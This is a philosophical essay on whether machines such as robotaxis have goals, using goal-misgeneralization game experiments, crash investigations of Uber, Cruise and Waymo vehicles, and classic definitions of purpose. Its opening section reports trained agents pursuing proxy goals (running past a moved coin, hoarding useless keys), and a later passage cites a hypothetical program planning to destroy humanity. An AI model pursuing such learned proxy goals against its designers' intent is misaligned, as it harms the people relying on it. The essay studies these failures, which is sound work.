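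It is hard to name any outcome the brake-light network is steering towards. It continues whatever the car is already doing, which in the recordings happened to look like caution. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of failure. The researchers trained a program to play a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

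*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward function in this game correctly rewarded only getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned identical scores on every training level, so the training did not favour learning one over the other.

In another of their games, the program earned points by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking one up always helped. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it could not use. Getting a key had been a subgoal, and a system that pursued keys only to open chests would have ignored the remaining keys once every chest was open.

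Something similar could happen to a robotaxi. Suppose that every trip in its training simulation ends at a marked taxi bay. The car would then earn the same reward whether it had learned to stop at the passenger's address or at a taxi bay. In a town without bays, it might drive competently past the address in search of one. The experiments used games and small networks. They show that this kind of training can produce a mismatch between the intended goal and the one the system pursues, but they are not evidence that any car on the road has this problem.

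### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the software's actions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

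The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. The software used these labels to assign goals to objects, which helped it predict where they would move. It gave a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no explicit goal, because Uber hadn't designed the software to account for jaywalking. Every time the label changed, the software also discarded its record of how the object had been moving. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, while she walked steadily into the car's path.

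At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around her. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

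The delay served to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms, an objective most passengers would share. But the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk or for the difference between a fast collision and a slower one, though both matter for safety. Once a crash was unavoidable, nothing in the program favored braking as hard as possible. The energy-based collision rule that Censi and colleagues suggested would have distinguished a fast collision from a slower one.

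Uber's engineers were relying on the operator to handle emergencies, so it would be unfair to conclude that they valued a smooth ride above a life. Part of the intended objective had never been in the software, because the company had assigned it to a person. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash and that the company's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep its record of an object's movement after changing the object's label, and to brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

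### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs these events from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, SAE International's term for a stable stop. Getting out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, and it is a clear example of a subgoal, because the car pulls over only because stopping at the roadside is supposed to be safer. Koopman points out that, despite the name, such a stop is not guaranteed to carry the least possible risk.

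The software had no representation of a person under the car. In a recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. It stopped the manoeuvre early only because a wheel was slipping, which it treated as a fault in the car's ability to move. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

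Koopman also criticizes what the car did before the crash. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car kept accelerating towards her and more than doubled its speed, because a learned model predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. She did leave the lane in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when someone is in a crosswalk, whether or not they expect the person to get out of the way in time. The car was avoiding a collision, which is only part of what the law requires.

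### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping for them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In some encounters, the software registered a school bus and the car yielded to it, but the software then determined that the waiting car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and "reasoned that it should proceed", in Waymo's words. In pursuing the objective of keeping out of the way, the software gave too little weight to the reason for stopping.

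This feature was already in the software, but it did not cause the problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as obstructing someone. The car's behaviour changed without any change to its objectives. The way the software ranked keeping out of others' way against staying put had done no visible harm until the new predictions brought the two into conflict.

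Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025 so that keeping out of the way would no longer take priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop signs were still out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus.

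To an onlooker, the January incident looked just like the earlier ones, but it had a different cause. The software had given priority to the wrong consideration in the autumn, whereas in January it acted on a false answer, so a better ranking of its objectives would not have helped. The regulator has not yet established how much of the remaining problem comes from each cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that it opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Its chief safety officer had earlier claimed, in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that the company's cars were safer around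 school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but it doesn't show what the cars were pursuing when they drove off.

### A different goal, or no goal?

One could conclude from these failures that the cars have goals, but not the advertised ones. The school bus incidents are the best evidence for this. "It was trying not to hold up the bus" explains why the car moved after it had already stopped, and why the trouble began when the software began detecting obstruction more often. Waymo also explains the incidents in these terms, and its engineers tried to fix the problem by changing which aim took priority.

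This reading is easy to take too far. The car put keeping out of the way ahead of an objective that should have come first, but it had other objectives at the same time, and it kept avoiding collisions as it passed the bus. A man who runs a red light because he is late for work still wants to arrive alive. The failure is good evidence that the car balanced its objectives badly, but it does little to show that some other goal had replaced safe transport.

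One could instead conclude that the car never had a goal. Before the Tempe crash, the software had predicted a collision, and anyone who expected the car to try to prevent it because its goal was safety would have been wrong. On this view, one could have predicted the car's behavior correctly from the program's rules, which were to wait one second, check whether the permitted braking could prevent the crash, and if not, slow down gently. The engineers' goals, such as avoiding false alarms, explain why those rules existed, but the car only followed them. When the engineers had written the wrong rule for a situation, the car had no further aim that could correct it.

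But this doesn't show that the car had no goal during the rest of the trip. The same software had been steering the car along its route for 19 minutes, and less than half a second before it registered the emergency, it had worked out a path around the obstacle. A human driver who freezes in an emergency can still have a destination. Similarly, a system may pursue an outcome across many situations even if a fixed reaction prevents it from achieving that outcome in one of them.

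A system can also pursue something and fail to achieve it. A driver who follows a wrong sign still has the goal of reaching the station. One way to tell such a mistake from a missing goal is to ask what the system would have done with correct information and no other change. The Cruise car would probably have stayed where it was, because Cruise told NHTSA that the defect was pulling over when that was not the desired response to a collision. The Waymo car in January would presumably have waited if the assistant had said "Yes". The answer for Tempe depends on the moment. If the software had recognized five seconds earlier that a person was walking across the road, it could have slowed down in time. But in the last 1.2 seconds it had correctly predicted the collision, and it still did not brake hard.

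A sceptic can accept all of this and describe it without mentioning goals. Perhaps the Cruise software contained only two rules, one for side impacts and one for running someone over, and picked the wrong one. That description explains a single incident as well as a goal does. To tell which is right, one would have to change the circumstances many times and check whether the car keeps finding ways to the same outcome. Crash investigators cannot do this because they study only the one case that happened.

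If the cars do have goals, their failures help show what those goals are. Before the crash, an observer might have credited the Uber car with the goal of not hurting people. Its behavior in the last second fits the narrower goal of avoiding collisions when moderate braking is enough. Either goal would have led to the same driving on nearly every trip.

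## What must a machine do to count as having a goal?

People can agree on all the facts of the Tempe crash and still disagree about whether the Uber car had a goal, because they define "goal" differently. Philosophers and engineers have defined it in four main ways that leave out experience, and whether experience belongs in the definition is a separate dispute. The four definitions, roughly from least to most demanding, require that a machine corrects its own errors, that it reaches the same end by different routes, that the end explains why the machine behaves as it does, or that something inside the machine represents the end and guides its choices.

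### Correcting errors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) give the least demanding definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in time or space to something else. They argue that some machines do not meet this definition. People design roulette wheels so that their behaviour is not directed towards any particular result. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final position. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo meets the definition because heading for the ship is part of how it works.

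The torpedo does this through *negative feedback*, which means that it uses its remaining error to adjust its course and reduce that error. Suppose it points 20 degrees to the right of a ship, and each second it turns back by half of the remaining error. The error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If it turned back by two and a half times the error instead, it would swing to 30 degrees on the left, then 45 on the right, then 67.5 on the left, and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such failures to what happens when patients with a damaged cerebellum lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

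*The Birth of Cybernetics* traces these ideas to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but similar mechanisms are common. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when it is warm enough. Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a flush toilet, in which a float sinks and opens a valve as the tank empties, then rises and closes it as the tank refills.

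Feedback also solved an old problem, which was that explaining behaviour by its goal seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. A torpedo guided by feedback turns because of where it is pointing now. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* still explains purpose this way, as control guided by the gap between the current state and a goal state.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definition was much too loose. He complained that it would make a perfectly still object "behave" whenever things moved around it, and that it relied on an undefined "correlation" between an object and its goal. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, if the clock runs down at midnight, it ends in a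 definite relation to midnight. We might refuse to call midnight its goal because nobody wanted it to stop then, but then we are using a person's wishes to decide.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that we must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, whatever performs it. Their example, which Cziko quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis if "mechanical sense organs and mechanical controls" guided the car instead of a human driver. If the car turns whenever the man turns, we can tell what it is heading for without knowing what anybody wants. The example answers the objection about the clock quite well, because the clock does nothing to make sure that it stops at midnight.

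The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the feedback definition does not work when the target is missing. A cat may wait at a hole that has no mouse in it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. We would still say that the cat is after a mouse and the salmon is heading for its stream, but neither animal can be receiving signals from something that does not exist. Similarly, a robotaxi could set off for a station that the city demolished last week if the station is still on its map. Even a real station sends the car no signals until the last moments of the trip, when it comes into view of the cameras.

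A defender can reply that feedback needs only a stored setting and a measurement to compare with it. The car compares its position with the coordinates on its map, just as a thermostat compares the temperature of a cold room with its setting, even though the room is not yet warm. This reply works, but it explains the machine's behavior by something inside the machine that represents the goal, so the defender concedes much of the case for the most demanding definition.

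Scheffler also pointed out that feedback can fit several goals at once. A torpedo that homes in on propeller noise reaches the noise and the ship together. To find out which it is steering towards, we would have to separate them, for example by towing a noisemaker behind the ship.

### Reaching the same end by another route

Other mid-century writers looked at what a system does across many circumstances. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite held that behaviour is more clearly goal-directed when it leads to the same end under a wider range of conditions. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff stressed that the response has to match the conditions. Suppose a box has fallen into one half of a lane, and a car will hit it unless the car steers towards the other half. A car that always steers right will avoid the box only when the box happens to be on the left, whereas a car directed towards avoiding it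 will steer to the clear side in both cases.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel used two criteria. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different paths, and *persistent* if it adjusts when something threatens to push it off course. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* repeats Nagel's example of the water in a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys and muscles change how much water they remove or release, and the blood returns to about 90% water.

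A marble in a bowl also meets both criteria. It reaches the bottom from any side, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. Nagel did not want to count it, since nearly every process that settles down would then have a goal. He therefore added that the disturbance and the correction must be independent except for the link the system itself creates. A Watt governor passes this test. It is a pair of spinning weights that fly outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the weights. The marble fails the test because gravity and the shape of the bowl determine the force that pulls it back from any given position.

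Bedau replies that smashing the bowl disconnects the marble's parts too, since pushing the marble then no longer produces a force that returns it. He then tests other repairs with strange pendulums. One hangs over a magnet, so that two independent forces bring it back to rest. The most elaborate has an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of its motion are very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Bedau concludes that these proposals leave out value, because goal-directed behaviour must benefit someone or something. The marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system if an animal uses them to keep its balance, or if a person uses them to check whether a surface is stable.

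A robotaxi would pass that test, because it benefits its passengers. But the game-playing program that kept collecting keys after it had run out of chests to open would fail, because the extra keys benefited nobody, even though the program clearly steered towards them. If we are worried about machines that pursue the wrong things, we need a definition that allows for worthless goals.

A better answer to the marble example treats flexibility as a matter of degree. If we stick a ridge of putty across one side of the bowl, the marble may come to rest against it, even though it would only need to roll sideways to get round. The Golden Gate pendulum can't get round a hand held in its path either. The causes of its motion are complicated, but it has only one way of returning to rest. A robotaxi whose exit is closed can take other routes to the station. The drawback of this answer is that it gives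 no sharp line, so the marble counts as having very little flexibility rather than none.

Okasha raises a problem that remains even if having a goal is a matter of degree. People often pursue a goal briefly and then give up. A woman who phones for a taxi, gets no answer and decides to stay at home did have a goal, but she neither persisted nor tried another route. If we reply that she would have persisted for as long as she had the goal, we can no longer tell from her behaviour when she had it, and we have to look for something in her head.

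### Why the behaviour exists

According to the philosopher Larry Wright, a system acts for the sake of an outcome if the action tends to bring about that outcome and the system does it *because* of that tendency. For example, an engineer fits a governor to an engine because governors keep engines steady, and a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought food before. The marble does not meet the second condition, because its tendency to reach the bottom does not explain why it rolls. It would roll in the same way if the slope led off the edge of a table.

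Ruth Millikan developed a similar idea for biology. A thing's *proper function* is the effect that helped its ancestors or earlier copies be reproduced. A thing can therefore fail to perform its function and still have it. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still what sperm are for, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today. The same reasoning explains the salmon whose stream has dried up. Its behaviour exists because earlier salmon found their streams.

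Critics object that if a thing's purpose depends on its history, two identical things could differ in whether they have one. Suppose a faulty computer fills its memory with random numbers that happen to match those in a trained driving network. A car using these numbers would take passengers to the station as well as any other car in the fleet. But the numbers did not come about because of their effects, so on this view they have no purpose.

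Defenders accept this result. A perfect copy of a banknote is still not money, because no bank issued it. This reasoning is reasonable about what something is *for*, but less convincing about goals, because we can predict what the car will do at the next junction without knowing where its numbers came from.

Wright gave an example of a behaviour whose goal differs from its function. Freshwater plankton rise and sink each day. According to Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which one can confirm with artificial lamps, but the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the real benefit is probably something else, such as avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's function need not be its goal.

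The coin game has the same structure. The training procedure kept the program's habits because they led to coins. If we look only at that history, we should say that the program had the written objective, so it was still after the coin when it ran straight past it, and it kept failing. If we look at what it does when the coin moves, we should say that it had a learned objective, which was to reach the right-hand end of the level.

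### Something that stands for the outcome

Another way to avoid backward causes is to say that a program written in advance guides the behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr defended this view for living things, with evolution as the source of the program. Nagel objected, as Okasha reports, that a knee jerk is programmed too, and nobody thinks it has a goal. Similarly, the one-second delay in Uber's software is a rule that controls the car without specifying any outcome.

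The fourth definition therefore requires a *representation*, an inner state that stands for the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour. A robotaxi can head for a demolished station because the station's coordinates are still in its memory. In the simplest version that Okasha describes, the system compares the representation with its actual state and then changes its actual state. He does not require the representation to be conscious.

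According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state represents something if its job is to indicate that thing, and it explains behaviour if it controls the behaviour because of what it indicates. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and so closes a switch. An electrician connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature. In an animal that learns, the animal's own experience forms the connection between the internal state and the behaviour. Dretske thinks this difference is important because the thermostat's connection came from someone who understood what the strip indicated. Whether a goal that comes from a maker can be the machine's own is also disputed.

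Learning machines fall somewhere between the thermostat and the animal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they all meet Dretske's criteria for agency because they learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But he counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents and those trained by supervised learning as non-agents. Reinforcement learning takes account of what an output leads to, so it can produce a system that acts now to get better inputs later. Supervised learning, which includes imitation of recorded drivers, only improves the match between each input and the right answer.

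Rather than giving a single verdict, Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system on its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. A robotaxi has a large direct impact on the world but plans its manoeuvres only a few seconds ahead, while a chess program plans far ahead but has little direct impact. Long-term planning and acting for reasons are hard to imagine without a representation of the outcome, though neither Dung nor Butlin makes such a representation the whole test.

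One objection is that this definition is circular. It has to explain why the numbers in the car's memory stand for the station and not for the car park beside it, and we are back to behaviour if the explanation is that the car drives to the station, or back to history if it is that engineers gave the numbers that job. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, distinguishes two positions on this. Some people treat representing a goal as just showing a certain pattern of behaviour, while others require real internal states that the system uses to calculate.

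Dretske's account can avoid this circularity because a strip can indicate the temperature, and learning can connect that indicator to a response, before anything has a goal. Even if representations get their meaning from behaviour or history, we still learn something by finding one. If changing one stored pair of coordinates sends the car to a museum by a sensible route, we learn that the car's behaviour depends on that stored destination. We could not have learned this just by watching the car arrive at the station.

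Another complaint is that the definition excludes animals that behave very cleverly. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. They first scan the scene, as though working out a route. But Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider picks its direction at each moment with a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Someone who defines goals by flexible behaviour would probably say that the spider is heading for its prey. If a goal requires a representation, though, the spider could be well adapted for catching prey without having that as a goal, unless some other part of it keeps track of the prey. This result counts against the definition, but it isn't absurd.

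The conference paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) places simple physical systems, organisms and AI systems on one continuum. It distinguishes systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "store and stabilise goal information", and proposes intervening on systems to tell the two kinds apart. A thermostat stores its setting but does nothing to stabilise it. If a child turns the dial, the thermostat steers just as readily towards the new temperature. A robotaxi on its way to the station likewise accepts a new destination from its passenger, but it would be strange to conclude that it had not been heading for the station before. Stabilising a goal therefore seems to make it more entrenched, but does not seem necessary for having one.

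### Five devices

The definitions are easiest to compare on machines simple enough that we know how they work. Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around, fires a laser at anything whose image is blue enough, and moves on. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram every time and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that inverts colours, it shoots at yellow things and does nothing to correct the mistake. Alexander then adds a separate module with human intelligence, which understands what a hologram is. The robot still shoots at the hologram, because nothing connects this understanding to the laser. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

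Cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed by giving the engine more power when the car slows down and less when it speeds up. *The Things We Do*, which contains Cziko's chapter, uses cruise control as a model of purposeful behaviour. The table compares these two devices with a thermostat, a planner and an end-to-end driving network.

| Device | Corrects errors | Same end by other routes | End explains the behaviour | Something stands for the outcome |
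|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Slightly: many disturbances, one remedy | Yes, through its designers | Only a setting |
| Blue-minimising robot | Barely: blue aims the shot, but nothing checks the result | No | Yes, if its builders wanted blue things destroyed | No |
| Cruise control | Yes | Slightly: hills and wind, one remedy | Yes, through its designers | Only a stored speed |
| Planner that scores predicted paths | Yes, because it replans | Yes, over the next few seconds | Yes, through its designers | Yes: predicted paths, compared by score |
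| End-to-end driving network | Usually | As far as its training carries over | Yes after training by reward, less clearly after imitation | Unknown until someone looks inside |

Cruise control gets the same results as the thermostat, although it moves a car. Both respond to the difference between a stored number and a measured one, and neither compares different ways of reducing it. If a hill is too steep for the engine to hold the set speed, cruise control does not look for a flatter road. Anyone who thinks a self-driving car obviously has a goal and a thermostat obviously doesn't must therefore base that distinction on something other than feedback.

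The definitions disagree most about the robot. Alexander suggests that Homeland Security might have built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. If so, that history would give every shot a purpose, including those at the hologram. But Alexander thinks the goal belonged to the department and was lost as soon as engineers turned it into code. His hologram is good evidence that the robot does not steer towards a world with less blue in it, but Millikan could accept that and still say the robot's purpose is to stop terrorists.

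In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai proposes a robot that behaves identically but works differently. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives every blue cell a negative score. It also shoots at the hologram, because its model cannot represent projectors. This robot represents the outcome and uses that representation to choose its shots. If behaviour is the only criterion, either both robots have a goal or neither does. If the criterion is how they work inside, Wei Dai's robot has a goal and a poor model of the world, while the original robot only follows a rule.

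An end-to-end driving network could be like either robot, so its last cell in the table gives no definite answer. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* notes that a reinforcement learning textbook likens systems that plan using a model of the world to goal-directed behaviour in animals, and likens systems that learn responses directly to habits. A network trained by reward may have learned either way of driving. Its history is also more complicated than the table suggests. If it only imitated human drivers, training kept whatever matched their paths, whether or not those paths led anywhere. But the company then tested several versions and released the one that brought passengers to their destinations safely, so safe arrival helps explain why this network is on the road.

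Even the easiest column has an exception. Most driving networks correct their errors, because drifting towards the kerb changes the camera image and the network steers back. The imagined network that learned to brake when the brake light was on would instead keep braking once it started, because braking turns the light on. This is *positive* feedback, which reinforces what a system is already doing, and Rosenblueth and colleagues expressly excluded it.

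The planner passes all four tests, but its goal differs from one test to the next. The error-correction test gives it the goal of staying in line with its latest picture of the road. The test of reaching the same end by different routes gives it the goal of getting past whatever is in the way. The history test gives it the goal of delivering passengers unhurt, because its designers chose the formula for that purpose. The representation test gives it the goal of finding the best-scoring path through the few seconds of driving it predicts. When all goes well, all four goals lead to the station. When the formula is wrong, as it was in most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined, someone who defines goals by history can still say that the car is for safe transport, while someone who defines them by what guides its choices has to say that it is pursuing a high score.

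## Does having a goal require consciousness?

None of the four definitions requires experience, and a planner meets all of them. But the definitions may leave out something essential, so this doesn't show that goals can exist without experience. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) says that something has a goal if its behaviour is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. On this definition, an unconscious car and a ray of light both have goals. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path, and Tegmark compares this to a lifeguard who runs some way along the beach before diving in because that gets her to a swimmer faster than a straight line would. Someone who thinks that goals need a mind will reply that Tegmark is describing something other than goals.

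There are three arguments for goals without consciousness that try to do more than define the word.

### The argument from explanation

1. Engineers can explain every step from the car's sensors to its steering, and predict what it will do, without mentioning experience.
2. If one can explain how something happens without mentioning experience, it can happen without experience.
3. So the car can drive to the station, coping with whatever gets in its way, without experience.
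4. Driving to the station in this way is having the goal of getting there.
5. So a system can have a goal without experience.

The first premise is well supported. When a layered car pulls out round a stopped van, an engineer can read off the costs the planner compared. In an end-to-end car, she may be unable to say briefly why the network chose that path, but she could still trace every multiplication that produced it. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines analysing a program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race. He then supposes that running the program also creates a form of consciousness. This would not change the prediction, because it came from the code.

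The second premise is true of movements but less clearly true of everything we call an action. A physiologist could explain every muscle contraction in a wink without mentioning that the person meant to send a signal. But a wink requires that intention, since an eyelid that closes by accident is only twitching. "Wink" therefore describes more than the movement the physiologist explained. If "goal" also describes more than movement, a complete explanation of the car's movements could leave out something that having a goal requires.

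The argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, which the two sides dispute. Someone who believes that goals need experience can accept the first three premises and draw the opposite conclusion. On this view, because engineers can explain the whole trip without referring to experience, they have given us no reason to think that the car has a goal.

A similar argument would apply to a human cab driver. Suppose neuroscientists could trace every step from the light entering her eyes to the pressure of her foot on the brake, mentioning only cells and chemicals. We would not conclude that she felt nothing. We might conclude that her driving did not depend on her feelings, or that the neuroscientists had been describing her feelings in other words. We have other grounds for thinking she is conscious, including what she tells us and how much she resembles us. We have no such grounds for the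 car, so the argument does support the more modest claim that nothing about the car's driving requires us to suppose it is conscious.

The view that a car needs experience before it can have a goal leaves open what the experience would add. In living things, it may add quite a lot. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues that consciousness has a useful function in organisms. A hand jerks away from a hot surface by reflex. If the reflex is too slow to prevent damage, pain follows and makes the person protect the burnt skin while it heals. Bruiger thinks that this more considered response allows planning and a wider range of behaviour. But a robotaxi can register a damaged sensor, drive more slowly for the rest of the trip and go to a depot for repair, all without any known need for pain. Consciousness may be how animals deal with damage, but not the only way to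 do it.

### The argument from human cases

A different approach starts with people, whom everybody agrees to have goals.

1. People sometimes do goal-directed things without being aware of what they are doing or of what guides them.
2. So pursuing a goal does not always require awareness at the time.
3. If it does not, then a system that is never aware of anything could pursue a goal.
4. So a system can have a goal without consciousness.

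The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from a woman known as D.F., who suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 and could no longer recognise shapes by sight. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, showed her a slot that could be set at different angles. When they asked her to hold up a card at the same angle as the slot, she did badly. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it the right way, and began turning it before her hand got there. Something in her brain was using the slot's angle to guide her hand, although she could not report that angle.

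De Gelder, Tamietto and colleagues (2008) describe a more striking case in *Intact Navigation Skills After Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex*. Two strokes had destroyed the main visual area on both sides of a man's brain, and he was blind by every ordinary test. The researchers asked him to walk down a corridor with obstacles in it. He walked round all of them without a stick and was not aware of having seen or avoided anything. Psychologists call this ability to respond to things without consciously seeing them *blindsight*.

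Both patients were aware of their main goals. D.F. knew she was posting a card, and the man knew he was walking down a corridor. D.F. was unaware of a piece of information she needed to reach her goal. The man's case goes a little further, because each detour round an obstacle looks like a small goal-directed act that he did not know he was performing. Still, the detours served a walk he had agreed to take.

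Evidence of goals that are themselves unconscious comes from research on *priming*, in which psychologists expose people to words or images and measure the effect on what they do next. Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001), in *The Automated Will*, gave volunteers a word-search puzzle, which for some included words such as "win", "succeed" and "strive". Those volunteers found more words in later puzzles than the others did. In another experiment, a voice on an intercom told volunteers to stop working. More than half of those who had seen the achievement words secretly carried on, compared with about a fifth of the rest. The researchers concluded that the words had activated a goal of doing well, which the volunteers pursued without knowing it.

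Other psychologists tried twice to reproduce the improvement in performance and failed (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, 2013). In the first attempt, with 98 people, those who had seen the achievement words did slightly worse than the others. The second, with 66 people, added a five-minute delay that was supposed to strengthen the effect, but again found no improvement. A meta-analysis of 133 priming studies, *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016), did find a small average effect, about a third of a standard deviation. But even a real effect would be weak evidence that people were pursuing a goal, since reading "win" and "strive" might simply make them more alert.

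Everyday driving may provide a better example. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of it. He must have kept to his lane and slowed down for other traffic. But he may have been conscious of the road throughout and simply have no memory of it. Tegmark raises the same possibility that people who fail to notice an object in plain sight saw it consciously but did not store the experience.

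Even if all these cases are what they seem, the third premise does not follow, because the people in them are otherwise conscious. D.F. could hear the instructions, understood what posting a card was and wanted to cooperate. The lorry driver had chosen his destination while wide awake. A person's unconscious pursuit of a goal may depend on a conscious life that gave her the goal.

The argument needs an example of a system that has never been conscious and clearly has goals. A bacterium is a possible example, though a disputed one. *Human Compatible* describes how *E. coli* alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling on the spot. When it senses that the glucose around it is increasing, it swims for longer before it tumbles, and so drifts towards food. But people who doubt that a car has goals usually doubt that bacteria do, for the same reason. Any example of a creature without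 consciousness will meet this objection, so no single example can settle the matter.

The patients show that not every part of pursuing a goal has to be conscious. Whatever guided D.F.'s hand to the slot seems to have done for her what a camera and some software would do for a robot arm. Someone who thinks her goal needed consciousness has to say which part of pursuing it did. The most plausible answer is her understanding of what she was trying to do.

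### The argument from consequences

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, treats "machines can't have goals" as a myth. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, argues roughly that a person driving down a road experiences colours and sounds, and a self-driving car may or may not experience anything, but if the car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether it does. Someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile would also not feel safe on being told that machines can't have goals.

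1. If a heat-seeking missile is chasing you, its goal of hitting you puts you in danger.
2. You are in the same danger whether or not the missile feels anything.
3. So the missile has this goal whether or not it feels anything.

The conclusion follows only because the first premise already includes the claim that the missile has a goal. A doubter can instead say that the missile is built so that it keeps turning towards your engine. This description is just as frightening, but it leaves open whether the missile has a goal. An avalanche can also kill you, and nobody infers from this that it has a goal.

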